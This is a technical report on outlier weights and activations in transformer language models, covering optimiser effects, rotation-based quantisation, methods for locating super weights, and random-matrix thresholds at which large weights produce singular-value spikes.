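Muon is the most widely tested alternative to Adam for language models. It takes the averaged gradient of a whole weight matrix, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and uses approximately UVᵀ as the update. Rotating the gradient to PUΣVᵀQᵀ rotates the update to PUVᵀQᵀ, so Muon has no preferred axes. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Llama-type model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They reported an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 1,818.56 with Adam. Muon was hardly better, at 1,575.12, when Adam still updated the embeddings, but using Muon for the embeddings as well gave 361.35.

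Combining Muon with two changes to the architecture lowered the kurtosis to 0.04. The changes were a single gain in each RMSNorm and a learned matrix next to the embedding and the unembedding that redistributes large values over the coordinates. Either change alone left the kurtosis at 66.69 or more. The full recipe also kept it near zero over one trillion tokens and increased training time by 2%. Together with the OrthoAdam results, this is good evidence that rogue dimensions can be avoided, but only by removing every source of preferred axes at once.

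In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and measured the ratio of the largest to the median activation. The ratio was lowest with Muon and highest with Shampoo, although Singh's analysis classes both as indifferent to rotation. Part of the reason may be that the models used the OLMo2 architecture, whose normalisation has a gain for each coordinate. A higher learning rate raised the ratio under every optimiser. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) likewise found that outliers grew more slowly with a lower learning rate, and also with a larger ε in Adam. The optimiser matters less in fine-tuning. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same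 on two.

### Rotating outliers away for quantisation

Quantisation, which stores numbers with few bits to save memory and time, provides the best practical evidence that residual axes are exchangeable. Four bits allow only 16 levels, and the largest number in a group usually sets the spacing between them, so one outlier leaves only a few levels for the other numbers. Rotating the axes before quantising spreads the outlier across many numbers. Park and colleagues list QuIP (2023) among the early uses of random rotations for this purpose.

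*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream of a finished model and parts of its attention and MLP layers. Before any rounding, the rotated model gives the same output as the original. After weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits, Llama2-70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on zero-shot tasks. Park and colleagues tested rotation on their own models. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of their Adam-trained model to 14,475, compared with 16.62 with QuaRot and 14.94 with SpinQuant, which learns its rotations from data. Their outlier-free model gained far less, going from 45.92 with plain rounding to 14.38 with QuaRot, as expected if the rotation helps mainly by reducing the error that outliers cause.

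Newer methods choose the rotation more carefully. *KurTail*, by Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, searches for the rotation that minimises kurtosis. *OffQ* (2026) reports that activations still vary widely after the best existing rotations, and turns the remaining outliers into offsets shared by groups of coordinates. A rotation can't remove an outlier completely, because it doesn't change the vector's length. If a rotation spread the activation of 2,622 that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate would still have a magnitude of 41, about 200 times the median.

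Low kurtosis does not guarantee that a model stays accurate after rounding. Vlassis and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Shampoo kept an average accuracy of 63.88% at 4 bits, while one trained with Muon fell to 47.75%, even though the Muon model had smaller outliers. Park and colleagues found Muon better than Adam at 4 bits, so Muon's effect probably depends on details of training.

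Quantisation results also provide little evidence about singular values. *S2D* (2026), a method that shrinks the largest singular values to make a model easier to quantise, treats their extreme size as an artefact of Adam, partly on the grounds that outliers vanish under rotation with no loss of performance. This supports the claim for entries and single coordinates, but it cannot support it for singular values because rotation doesn't change them.

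### A procedure

The first step is folding, which multiplies the normalisation gains into the matrices that read from them and, for LayerNorm, moves the subtraction of the mean into the writing matrices. The second step is to balance each hidden unit of a gated MLP, so that its row in W_up and its column in W_down have the same length, and to recompute σ for both matrices. For a Llama-type model with RoPE, none of the function-preserving changes described above then alters the quantities in the last column of this table.

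| Matrix | Gains to fold in | Axis with a fixed meaning | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_gate | MLP normalisation | rows (hidden units) | row lengths |
| W_up and W_down | MLP normalisation, into W_up only | rows of W_up, columns of W_down (hidden units) | the shared length for each hidden unit; singular values after balancing |
| W_Q and W_K | attention normalisation | pairs of rows within a head | for each pair, its length in W_Q times its length in W_K |
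| W_V and W_O | attention normalisation, into W_V only | none inside a head | singular values of W_O W_V for each head |

Large single entries and oversized rows of W_down are still worth recording, because released models have them and pruning and rounding act on entries. A report should give them in the model's original stream axes and in units of σ, and state whether the gains were folded in and the hidden units balanced, along with the optimiser and seed if known. For an entry in W_down, it should also give the length of the entry's column, because a weight of 100σ in a column of 119σ remains visible in any choice of stream axes, whereas an entry of 7σ in a column of ordinary length does not.

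## Finding unusually large weights, rows and columns

Whether a weight counts as unusually large depends on what it is compared with, and published searches use different comparisons, which the steps below combine. The steps assume the model's original stream axes, with the normalisation gains folded in and the hidden units balanced.

1. Estimate σ as 1.48 times the median absolute weight. For Gaussian weights this equals the standard deviation, and a few huge weights barely change it.
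2. List every weight above 7σ.
3. Count the weights above 4σ in each row and column, and look for counts well above chance.
4. In each column of W_down, divide the largest absolute weight by the median one. A ratio of 1,000 or more is typical of columns with a known super weight.
5. Compute the length of the row or column for each residual stream coordinate. Flag lengths more than four standard deviations above the average, then recompute them without their largest entry.
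6. Run some text through the model and record the largest input and output of each W_down.

Only the last step requires running the model.

### Large entries that arise by chance

Among N independent Gaussian weights, the expected number larger than tσ in absolute value is 2N(1 − Φ(t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this number for a query matrix and a down-projection of Llama-7B, and for a whole model with 7 billion weights.

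| Threshold | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 11,008 | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 1,063 | 2,856 | 443,000 |
| 5σ | 9.6 | 26 | 4,000 |
| 6σ | 0.03 | 0.09 | 14 |
| 7σ | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The largest entry of the down-projection would typically be about 5.7σ, so a weight of 5σ is not unusual, but a weight of 7σ would be surprising anywhere in the model.

A threshold of 4σ is too low for finding single weights, because a real outlier of 4.5σ can't be distinguished from the thousand or so entries that exceed 4σ by chance. It works much better for finding bands, which are rows or columns with many large entries. The 1,063 chance entries are spread evenly over the square matrix, about one for every four rows, and the probability that at least one row has five or more is only 3%. A row with twenty entries above 4σ is therefore clear evidence of structure, even if none of the twenty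 is remarkable alone.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues used the threshold this way in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. They mapped all entries above four standard deviations in the attention matrices of 11 models and looked for repeated bands, because isolated entries of that size can occur by chance. The query matrices had bands of rows, which they linked to particular attention heads, and the output matrices had bands of columns.

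Trained attention matrices have far more large entries than the Gaussian calculation predicts. In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues counted 883,337 query weights above the threshold. Another table in their paper gives a much lower total (checked in the next section). Gaussian weights would give about 34,000 in the 32 query matrices, so the larger count is 26 times what the calculation predicts. For the value matrices, their count of 98,866 is about 12 times the Gaussian prediction. Most of these entries probably belong to a heavy tail shared by many weights.

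The Gaussian figures are a better guide to MLP matrices. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a curve to the absolute weights of each matrix, leaving out the smallest and largest 10%. The curve gives the share of weights above x as exp(−(x/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k the shape. Gaussian weights give k ≈ 1.205, and a lower k means a more spread-out distribution.

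The median k was between 1.186 and 1.204 for the MLP matrices of 12 models. For the separate query and key matrices, it was between 0.76 and 0.99 in two OLMo models and between 1.10 and 1.16 in five newer models whose query heads share keys and values. The fit leaves out the largest weights, so an MLP matrix could still have a heavy tail. These values suggest that σ is a sensible unit for MLP matrices, but a long list of weights above 7σ in a query or key matrix may only reflect the shape of the whole distribution.

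### Comparing a weight with its matrix, column and row

A large weight can be compared with the whole matrix, with the other weights in its column or with those in its row, and the results can be very different. The next table shows three invented cases in a down-projection with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, assuming Gaussian weights apart from the stated exceptions.

| Weight and its surroundings | In units of σ | Divided by the column's median absolute weight | Divided by the row's mean absolute weight |
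|---|---|---|---|
| 100σ, ordinary row and column | 100 | 148 | 125 |
| 20σ, other weights in the column 50 times smaller than usual | 20 | 1,483 | 25 |
| 20σ, all weights in the row 5 times larger than usual | 20 | 30 | 5 |

By chance, the largest weight in a column of this matrix would be about 5.6 times the column's median, and the largest in a row about 5 times the row's mean. The weight of 20σ in the bottom line of the table is therefore about as large as expected for the largest weight in its row, and the outlier is the row as a whole.

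The column comparison works better for W_down in one respect. Shifting scale between a hidden unit's weights in W_up and W_down changes the other two measures but not the column's ratio of largest to median.

A weight of normal size can have a high column ratio if the median of its column is tiny. This could happen in practice, since Ding found a group of suppressed hidden units in an early layer of a Qwen model, with unusually small rows in W_gate and W_up and unusually small columns in W_down. A search should therefore report the weight's size in units of σ along with the ratio.

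### Locating a super weight from activation spikes

Yu and colleagues find super weights by running the model once on a short prompt. For each layer they record the largest absolute activation entering W_down and the largest one leaving it. Write a_j for the activation of hidden unit j and y_i for the output at stream coordinate i, both at the same token. Then

y_i = W_down[i, 1] a_1 + W_down[i, 2] a_2 + … .

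If a_j and W_down[i, j] are both far larger than the other activations and weights, their product dominates the sum and y_i ≈ W_down[i, j] a_j. The super weight's column is then the index of the input spike, and its row is the index of the output spike. In layer 2 of Llama-7B, the input spike was at hidden unit 7003 and the output spike at coordinate 3968, so the super weight is W_down[3968, 7003].

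They then set this weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk substantially. Zeroing the weight in Llama-7B reduced the massive activation by 75%, so other weights must produce the rest. Dividing W_down[i, j] a_j by y_i before removing anything shows how much of the spike comes from one weight. A ratio near 1 means that nearly all of it does, while a much smaller ratio means that several hidden units contribute.

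Searching for spikes requires a definition of one. Wesel (2025), in the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, reports that the code from Yu and colleagues looks for activations above 50 in both the input and output of the same W_down. A fixed threshold is convenient but has no general meaning, because the size of the output spike depends on the overall scale of the residual stream, which doesn't affect the model's predictions. It is safer to compare each spike with the median activation in its layer.

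Wesel applied the search to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs, and found that some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but disappeared in averages over 100 varied prompts. Every model had candidates, but removing them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. After the first round of removals, spikes remained at the input or the output of W_down but never at both, so the method gave no further candidates.

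The positions are more stable in an ordinary dense model. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions, spread over layers 1 to 12, appeared for every passage. The next most frequent position appeared for 63% of passages, and they found 58 different positions in total. The set settled after about 100 passages, which is a reasonable sample size for a careful search. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for an OLMo-1B model, so a position that always produces a spike is still only a candidate super weight.

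### The published coordinates

The table below rearranges Yu and colleagues' directory of super weights, which also appears on Apple's research site, on a page titled *The Super Weight*. All the weights are in down-projection matrices, and layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer | Row (stream coordinate) | Column (hidden unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 |
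| Llama-30B | 3 | 5633 | 12817 and 17439 |
| Llama-30B | 10 | 5633 | 14386 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B 0724 | 1 | 1764 | 1710 and 8041 |
| OLMo-7B 0724 | 1 | 269 | 7467 |
| OLMo-7B 0724 | 2 | 269 | 8275 |
| OLMo-7B 0724 | 7 | 269 | 453 |
| OLMo-7B 0724 | 24 | 269 | 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2 | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 808 |
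| Phi-3-mini | 4 | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 2723 |

Of the 21 weights, 18 are in layers 1 to 4. Yu and colleagues list one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, although they describe super weights as always lying in an early layer. A search that stops after the first few layers would miss it. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to move the weights. The chat version of Llama-2-7B and the instruct version of Mistral-7B have theirs at the same coordinates as the base models.

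When a model has several super weights, they usually share a row or a column. In Llama-13B, two hidden units write to stream coordinate 2231 in the same layer. In OLMo-7B, four units in four different layers all write to coordinate 269. In Phi-3-mini, the super weights within each layer instead share a hidden unit. Unit 808 writes to three coordinates in layer 2, and unit 2723 writes to the same three in layer 4. The rest of a super weight's row and column, and the same row in other layers, are therefore good places to look for more.

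The directory may also be incomplete for the models it covers. Llama-2-7B has massive activations at coordinates 1415 and 2533, but the directory lists a weight only for 2533. A search that records only the largest output in each layer would miss a second coordinate written by the same hidden unit.

*House of Cards* (2024) partly checks the directory's results. It ranks hidden units by the size of their activations inside the MLP, so it identifies columns of W_down rather than single entries. Its top unit matches the directory's for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and for layer 2 of Phi-3-mini. Its layer numbers are one higher than the directory's because it counts from 1. It also covers models missing from the directory, identifying unit 2427 in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, unit 16581 in layer 4 of Llama-3-70B and unit 11891 in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-405B.

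### Searching with the weights alone

Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, needed to find super weights without running the model. Their compression method stores weights in blocks of eight that share one scale. When a block has one huge weight and seven near zero, rounding causes errors in the small weights, and the massive activation then amplifies these errors. In Llama-2-7B, a single column with this problem caused 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss from an earlier method that compressed all blocks equally.

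They mark a column as a candidate if its largest absolute weight is at least 1,000 times its median absolute weight. This rule alone recovered the published super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. The directory above has no entry for Llama-3-8B, so it can confirm only the two Llama-2 results. In a column of otherwise ordinary weights, a ratio of 1,000 would require a weight of about 670σ. A smaller super weight can pass only if the other weights in its column are unusually small.

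The recovery shows that the rule can find known super weights, but Ren and colleagues don't report how many other columns pass. Their method keeps at most the 32 highest ratios. They also use a second rule for models whose massive activations come without a weight spike. It estimates the typical squared activation of each hidden unit from the gains and the weights of W_gate and W_up, and marks units whose estimate is at least 100 times the average. The final list has the four columns that rank highest on either rule. They chose four based on Llama-2-7B.

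An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a similar ratio in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, dividing the largest weight in each column by the column's mean. In Llama-2-7B, the extreme columns were in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two layers. The known super weight is in the second layer, but the directory lists none in the last two. They also found that the massive activations fade in the final layers because values of the opposite sign cancel them. Large weights there may produce those opposing values, so a high column ratio late in the network does not necessarily indicate a weight that creates a massive activation.

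Their formal definition of a weight outlier is different again. It requires a weight to exceed 1,000 times the mean absolute value of its row, or about 800σ in an ordinary row, which few weights could do. Anyone who reuses the 1,000 figure needs to know whether it refers to a row or a column.

The largest weights in other models can be much smaller. Ding found that in the fully trained Pythia-70m, the largest weight outside the query, key and value matrices had an absolute value of 1.2, or 14.3 times the 99th percentile. That percentile comes from 14,155,776 weights pooled from 18 matrices in six layers, so the ratio doesn't give the weight's size relative to its own matrix. The 99th percentile of the absolute values of Gaussian weights is 2.58σ, which puts this weight at about 37σ. The largest of that many Gaussian weights would be about 5.5σ by chance, or 2.1 times the 99th percentile.

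The outlier developed during training. At the first step, the largest weights were no bigger than the fitted curve predicts. By step 5,000, one weight had reached about 1.0, or 9.8 times the 99th percentile, and at the final step, 143,000, it was 1.2. Ding also compared the largest weight in each layer with that layer's 99th percentile in eight models. The median ratio ranged from 6.6 in Pythia-160m to 27.7 in OLMo-1-7B, where one layer reached 107.

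Ding calls these weights super-weights based only on their size, since the study removed none of them. If the rest of its column is ordinary, the 37σ Pythia weight would have a column ratio of about 55 and would fail the test of Ren and colleagues by a wide margin. In this report's terms, it is an entrywise outlier whose importance is unknown.

Absolute values are even less useful for comparing models. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the largest weights reach 1.20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Yet OLMo-1B has known super weights, while removing the top two weights in the Qwen model did no measurable harm. Ranking weights by size still helps find the right kind of matrix, since down-projections held 80% of the ten largest weights and 52% of the hundred largest. Size and column ratio work best for producing a short list, which activation spikes can then narrow down.

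### Long rows and columns across layers

Each residual stream coordinate has its own column in W_Q, W_K and W_V and its own row in W_O. If the 4,096 weights in a column are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, the column's length is close to 64σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.71σ. Dewage and colleagues flag a coordinate if its length is more than four standard deviations above the average for the matrix. For pure noise this threshold would be 66.8σ, so a column would be flagged if all its weights were 4.5% larger in magnitude than usual.

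A single weight of 20σ could have the same effect, since it brings the length of an ordinary column to about 67σ. If the column's length returns to normal when the largest entry is left out, that one weight is the outlier; otherwise, the excess is spread across many weights. Column lengths vary more in real matrices than in noise, so the threshold is higher and a single weight must be larger to push a column past it.

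Looking across layers makes the test much stricter. In pure noise, about four coordinates would pass somewhere in the 32 query matrices of a Llama-7B model. The probability that any coordinate passes in three or more layers would be less than one in a million. Dewage and colleagues call a coordinate persistent if it does so. They found the following numbers of persistent coordinates:

| Matrix | BERT-base | Llama-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
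|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 3 | 21 | 33 | 87 |
| W_K | 7 | 51 | 52 | 98 |
| W_V | 0 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| W_O | 2 | 15 | 17 | 43 |
| At least one of the four | 11 | 52 | 54 | 164 |

Chance can't explain these numbers, but the persistent coordinates are still a small minority of the 4,096 in each Llama model. They are more common in the matrices that compute attention scores than in those that carry values.

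Llama-2-7B's super weight is in row 2533 of the down-projection matrix in layer 1. Column 2533 is an outlier in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the key matrices of 12 and the value matrix of one. Row 2533 is an outlier in the output matrices of 13 layers. A search limited to the layer 1 down-projection would have found one large entry and missed the long columns in the attention blocks.

Other persistent coordinates follow different patterns. Coordinate 1512 of the same model is an outlier in all 32 output matrices but in only three query matrices and two key matrices, and it is not one of the two coordinates with massive activations. Many attention layers write to it with large weights without making its activations extreme, so measuring the lengths of rows and columns can't replace measuring activations.

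Dewage and colleagues measured the stored matrices without folding in the normalisation gains, so the long columns in W_Q for coordinate 2533 may be compensating for a small gain. Ren and colleagues report that models give small gains to some of the coordinates with massive activations. Multiplying each column by its gain and measuring the lengths again would show whether that is the case here.

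## Calculating when a large weight or row becomes a singular-value outlier

A search through the entries can find a weight of 20σ or an unusually long row in a matrix whose singular values look like those of pure noise. For one large weight in a matrix with m rows and n columns, the dividing line is the fourth root of mn, in units of σ. A weight below this size leaves no trace at the top of the spectrum. A weight of size a above it produces a spectral spike at

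s = √((a² + m)(a² + n)) / a.

In a down-projection of Llama-7B, with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, the threshold is 82σ. Noise alone rarely produces a weight above 6σ, so a weight between about 6σ and 82σ stands out among the entries but does not produce an outlier singular value.

The calculations below give weights, lengths and singular values in units of σ. As before, they assume folded gains and balanced hidden units.

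### Deriving the threshold for one weight

Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters found the threshold with a self-consistency argument in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices* (2006). The steps below apply the same idea directly to a rectangular matrix.

Let W be a noise matrix X, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1, plus an extra weight a in row i and column j. A singular value s and its unit vectors u and v satisfy Wv = su and Wᵀu = sv. Let x be entry i of u and y be entry j of v. Without the noise, row i of the first equation would be ay = sx and row j of the second would be ax = sy, which together give s = a.

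The noise adds feedback. Entry x affects entry k of v through the noise weight X_ik, and the same noise weight carries the effect back to row i. The returning effect is proportional to X_ik², which is positive whatever the sign of the weight, so the contributions from all n columns add up. Call their total Rx. In the same way, column j receives a total of Cy through the m rows. The two equations become

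ay + Rx = sx and ax + Cy = sy,

and combining them gives a² = (s − R)(s − C).

To find R, take any other column k. It receives X_ik x from row i and has its own feedback C, so s v_k = X_ik x + C v_k, and therefore v_k = X_ik x/(s − C). Adding up X_ik v_k over the n columns, with X_ik² equal to 1 on average, gives R = n/(s − C). The same argument for the other side gives C = m/(s − R). Putting these into the equation for a² and solving for s gives

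s² = (a² + m)(a² + n)/a² = (√m + √n)² + (a − √(mn)/a)².

The first term of the last expression is the square of the bulk edge, and the second term is zero when a² = √(mn). The spike therefore meets the bulk at the threshold where a is the fourth root of mn. Below this threshold, the formula's value rises again as a decreases, but it no longer describes a singular value, because (s − R)(s − C) is larger than √(mn) everywhere outside the bulk and so cannot equal a².

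*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves the result for Gaussian noise. Its theorem covers any fixed low-rank matrix added to the noise, and a single weight is the simplest case. For an n × m matrix with n ≤ m, the paper scales the noise entries to have variance 1/m, so its threshold is (n/m)^(1/4).

### Worked values for a down-projection

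The spike equals the length of the weight's column, √(a² + m), times the length of its row, √(a² + n), divided by the weight. The table applies this formula to a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, whose bulk edge is at 168.9.

| Weight | Length of its column | Length of its row | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.1 | 106.8 | 168.9 (bulk edge) |
| 50 | 81.2 | 116.2 | 168.9 (bulk edge) |
| 82 | 104.0 | 133.1 | 168.9 (threshold) |
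| 90 | 110.4 | 138.2 | 169.6 |
| 100 | 118.7 | 144.9 | 172.1 |
| 150 | 163.1 | 183.1 | 199.0 |
| 200 | 210.0 | 225.8 | 237.1 |
| 400 | 405.1 | 413.5 | 418.8 |

Just above the threshold, the singular value rises very slowly as the weight grows, because its excess over the edge depends on the square of the small difference between the weight and the threshold. A weight of 100σ puts the singular value only 2% above the edge. At 400σ, the singular value is within 5% of the weight itself.

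The random variation of the edge matters little at this size. *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates* (Heiny and Mikosch, 2016) gives the formula for this variation, which Johnstone proved for Gaussian entries. For this shape, the largest singular value of pure noise averages about 168.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and exceeds 169.2 only 1% of the time. A weight of about 87σ is predicted to produce a singular value of 169.2, so the practical threshold in pure noise is a few σ above 82σ.

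A spread-out pattern of the same strength gives the same largest singular value. Suppose the added matrix is 200σuvᵀ, where every entry of the unit vectors u and v has the same magnitude. Each weight then changes by 200σ/√(4,096 × 11,008), or about 0.03σ, which is too small to find by searching the entries. The largest singular value is still 237.1σ, because rotating the axes can turn the pattern into a single weight of 200σ without changing the distribution of the Gaussian noise.

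### Thresholds in published models

Because the threshold grows with the size of the matrix, a weight large enough to create a singular-value outlier in a small model may not create one in a large model. For a square matrix, the threshold is σ times the square root of the width, or 64σ for the 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices of Llama-7B.

Ding's ratios compare each layer's largest weight with its 99th percentile. The next table shows them converted to units of σ, as if the ordinary weights were Gaussian, alongside the threshold for each model's MLP matrices.

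| Model | MLP matrix | Threshold | Largest weight, median layer | Largest weight, most extreme layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 × 2,048 | 32 | 19 | 40 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 × 3,072 | 39 | 17 | 35 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 × 4,096 | 45 | 21 | 50 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 × 8,192 | 64 | 29 | 55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 × 16,384 | 91 | 22 | 81 |
| OLMo-1-7B | 4,096 × 11,008 | 82 | 71 | 276 |
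| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 × 13,824 | 92 | 45 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 × 12,288 | 84 | 45 | 104 |

In each of the eight models, the largest weight in the median layer is below the MLP threshold, and only four models have any layer where the largest weight is above it. These comparisons are rough because the percentile pools several matrices with different spreads, and the largest weight may be in an attention matrix, where the threshold is lower. Still, they suggest that in most layers the largest weight would not produce a singular-value outlier.

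The Pythia-70m outlier from the previous section is about 37σ, or about 46σ if σ is taken from the scale of Ding's fitted curve. In one of the model's MLP matrices, the bulk edge would be at 67.9σ and the spike between 68.5σ and 71.9σ. In the smaller attention output matrix, the edge would be at 45.3σ and the spike between 50.8σ and 57.1σ. The weight should therefore produce a singular value above the bulk in either matrix, but the case is borderline in an MLP matrix, where the spike could be less than 1% above the edge.

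At step 5,000 of training, the same outlier was only about 25σ, so in an MLP matrix it would still have been below the threshold. It later passed the threshold partly because the ordinary weights shrank. The outlier grew by about 20%, while the 99th percentile fell from about 0.10 to 0.08. So a new spectral spike during training doesn't always mean a large weight has just appeared.

### Several large weights in one matrix

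Two large weights a and b in the same row or column act as one weight of size √(a² + b²), because together they form a rank-one matrix of that strength. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, four weights of 60σ in one row have a combined strength of 120σ and produce a spike at 180.7σ, although none of them could produce one alone. Reaching the threshold takes 17 weights of 20σ in one row or column, or 68 weights of 10σ.

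Large weights that share no row or column do not combine. Each must pass the threshold alone, and each one that does adds a separate spike. Biroli and colleagues cite a stronger theorem by Péché for Hermitian matrices (symmetric ones, if the entries are real). By this theorem, adding a matrix whose rank is a vanishing fraction of the matrix size does not change the statistics of the top eigenvalue if the added matrix's largest eigenvalue is below the threshold. A hundred weights of 50σ scattered over different rows and columns of the down-projection should therefore leave no visible spike.

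For other arrangements, the signs matter too. For example, four weights of 50σ can sit at the corners of a rectangle, so that two rows and two columns each contain two of them. If all four are positive, they form a single piece of strength 100σ, which produces a spike at 172.1. If one is negative, they form two pieces of strength 71σ each, and neither produces a spike. The general method is to copy the large weights into an otherwise empty matrix, compute its singular values, and substitute each one for a in the formula.

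Among the published super weights, the pair in Llama-13B and each group of three in Phi-3-mini combine in this way because they share a row or column of one matrix. The four in OLMo-7B can't combine because each is in a different matrix.

### Long rows and columns

A row can also be unusual because all its weights are somewhat too large. If the other rows are Gaussian noise, the singular values depend on this row only through its length. To see why, rotate the n column axes until the whole row points along one axis. The row becomes a single large entry, and the other rows are still Gaussian noise. For a row of length L, the formula for one weight becomes

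s = L √(1 + m/(L² − n)),

and the row produces a spike when L is greater than √(n + √(mn)). For a column, m and n change places.

| In a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix | Ordinary length | Length needed for a spike | Increase needed if all its weights are larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row (stream coordinate) | 105 | 133 | 27% |
| Column (hidden unit) | 64 | 104 | 62% |

The lengths in the third column are also the lengths of the row and column that contain a single weight of 82σ. The singular values are the same whether the excess comes from one weight or from thousands. A row with weights twice the usual size produces a spike at 222.5 even if no single weight stands out, and a column with weights twice the usual size produces one at 176.2.

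Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the corresponding result for noise that need not be Gaussian, if the average fourth power of its entries is finite. In their result, a row's variance must exceed 1 + √(m/n) times the ordinary variance to produce an outlier singular value. The square root of this threshold is the factor of 1.27 in the table. For a column, the variance threshold is 1 + √(n/m) times the ordinary variance.

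In their simulations, the formula works well at moderate sizes. They generated 1,000 by 2,000 matrices in which two directions had 3 and 4 times the normal variance. The formula gives 3.75 and 4.67 for the two largest eigenvalues (squared singular values divided by 2,000). The simulated values were 3.78 and 4.59 with Gaussian entries, and 3.76 and 4.67 with entries of +1 and −1 before scaling. Gaussian matrices of only 100 by 200 gave 3.55 and 4.66.

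In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of noise, a column must be 41% longer than average to produce a spectral spike, but only 4.5% longer to stand out in the earlier test for long rows and columns. A stream coordinate can therefore have long columns in the query matrices of many layers without producing a spike in any of them.

A row of unusually small weights can produce a singular value below the bulk. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, this happens when the row's weights are less than 62% of the usual size. A column of small weights does not have this effect, because Baik and Silverstein's theorem gives such outliers only for rows or columns, whichever are fewer. Suppressed hidden units like the ones Ding found in Qwen models are columns of W_down, which has more columns than rows, so a few of them would not produce outliers at either end of the spectrum.

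### Heavy-tailed entries

The threshold also explains what happens when the entries have heavy tails, so that very large weights occur by chance. Suppose the probability that a weight exceeds t falls off like 1/t^μ. The expected number of weights, out of mn, that exceed the fourth root of mn is then proportional to (mn)^(1 − μ/4). As the matrix grows, this number shrinks to zero if μ is above 4 and grows without limit if μ is below 4.

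Student's t distribution, whose tail exponent μ equals its degrees of freedom, illustrates the difference. The table gives the expected number of independent weights above the threshold, after scaling the weights to a standard deviation of 1.

| Tail exponent | 512 × 2,048 matrix | 4,096 × 11,008 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 35 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

With an exponent of 3, dozens of spikes would appear in the larger matrix even though nothing was learned. Biroli and colleagues give a similar example from finance. For 500 series of 1,000 price changes each, with a tail exponent of 3, they expect a largest eigenvalue of about 8, compared with a bulk edge of 2.914, even if the series are independent.

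*Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of heavy tailed random matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) proved that for tail exponents below 4, the top singular value of a large matrix is close to its largest entry, the second is close to the second largest entry, and so on. The result covers rectangular matrices whose sides grow in proportion.

Heiny and Mikosch extended this result to matrices in which one side grows much faster than the other. In very elongated matrices with an exponent between 2 and 4, the largest entry alone may be a poor guide, because the many ordinary entries in its row or column also contribute. The length of the longest row or column along the shorter side then gives the right answer. In their simulation of 200 by 1,000 matrices with an exponent of 1.6, row lengths predicted the top eigenvalues much more accurately than single entries.

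In sparse matrices, large entries can produce outliers with even less extreme tails. Auffinger and Tang (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of sparse, heavy tailed random matrices*, studied n-column matrices with about n^κ nonzero entries per row, where κ is between 0 and 1. The critical exponent becomes 2(1 + 1/κ), which is 4 for a full matrix and 6 when each row has about √n nonzero entries. Fewer noise entries lower the bulk edge, so a large entry can exceed it more easily. Pruning a weight matrix has the same effect. Zeroing a random 90% of the down-projection's weights while keeping one large weight reduces the noise level by a factor of 3.2 and lowers the threshold from 82 to 26 times the original σ.

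The rule about exponents describes very large matrices, and real ones can be too small for it to apply. Biroli and colleagues simulated symmetric matrices with 1,000 rows and an exponent of 5, for which spikes should disappear as the matrix grows. With the tail strength they chose, 75% of the matrices still had an entry above the threshold.

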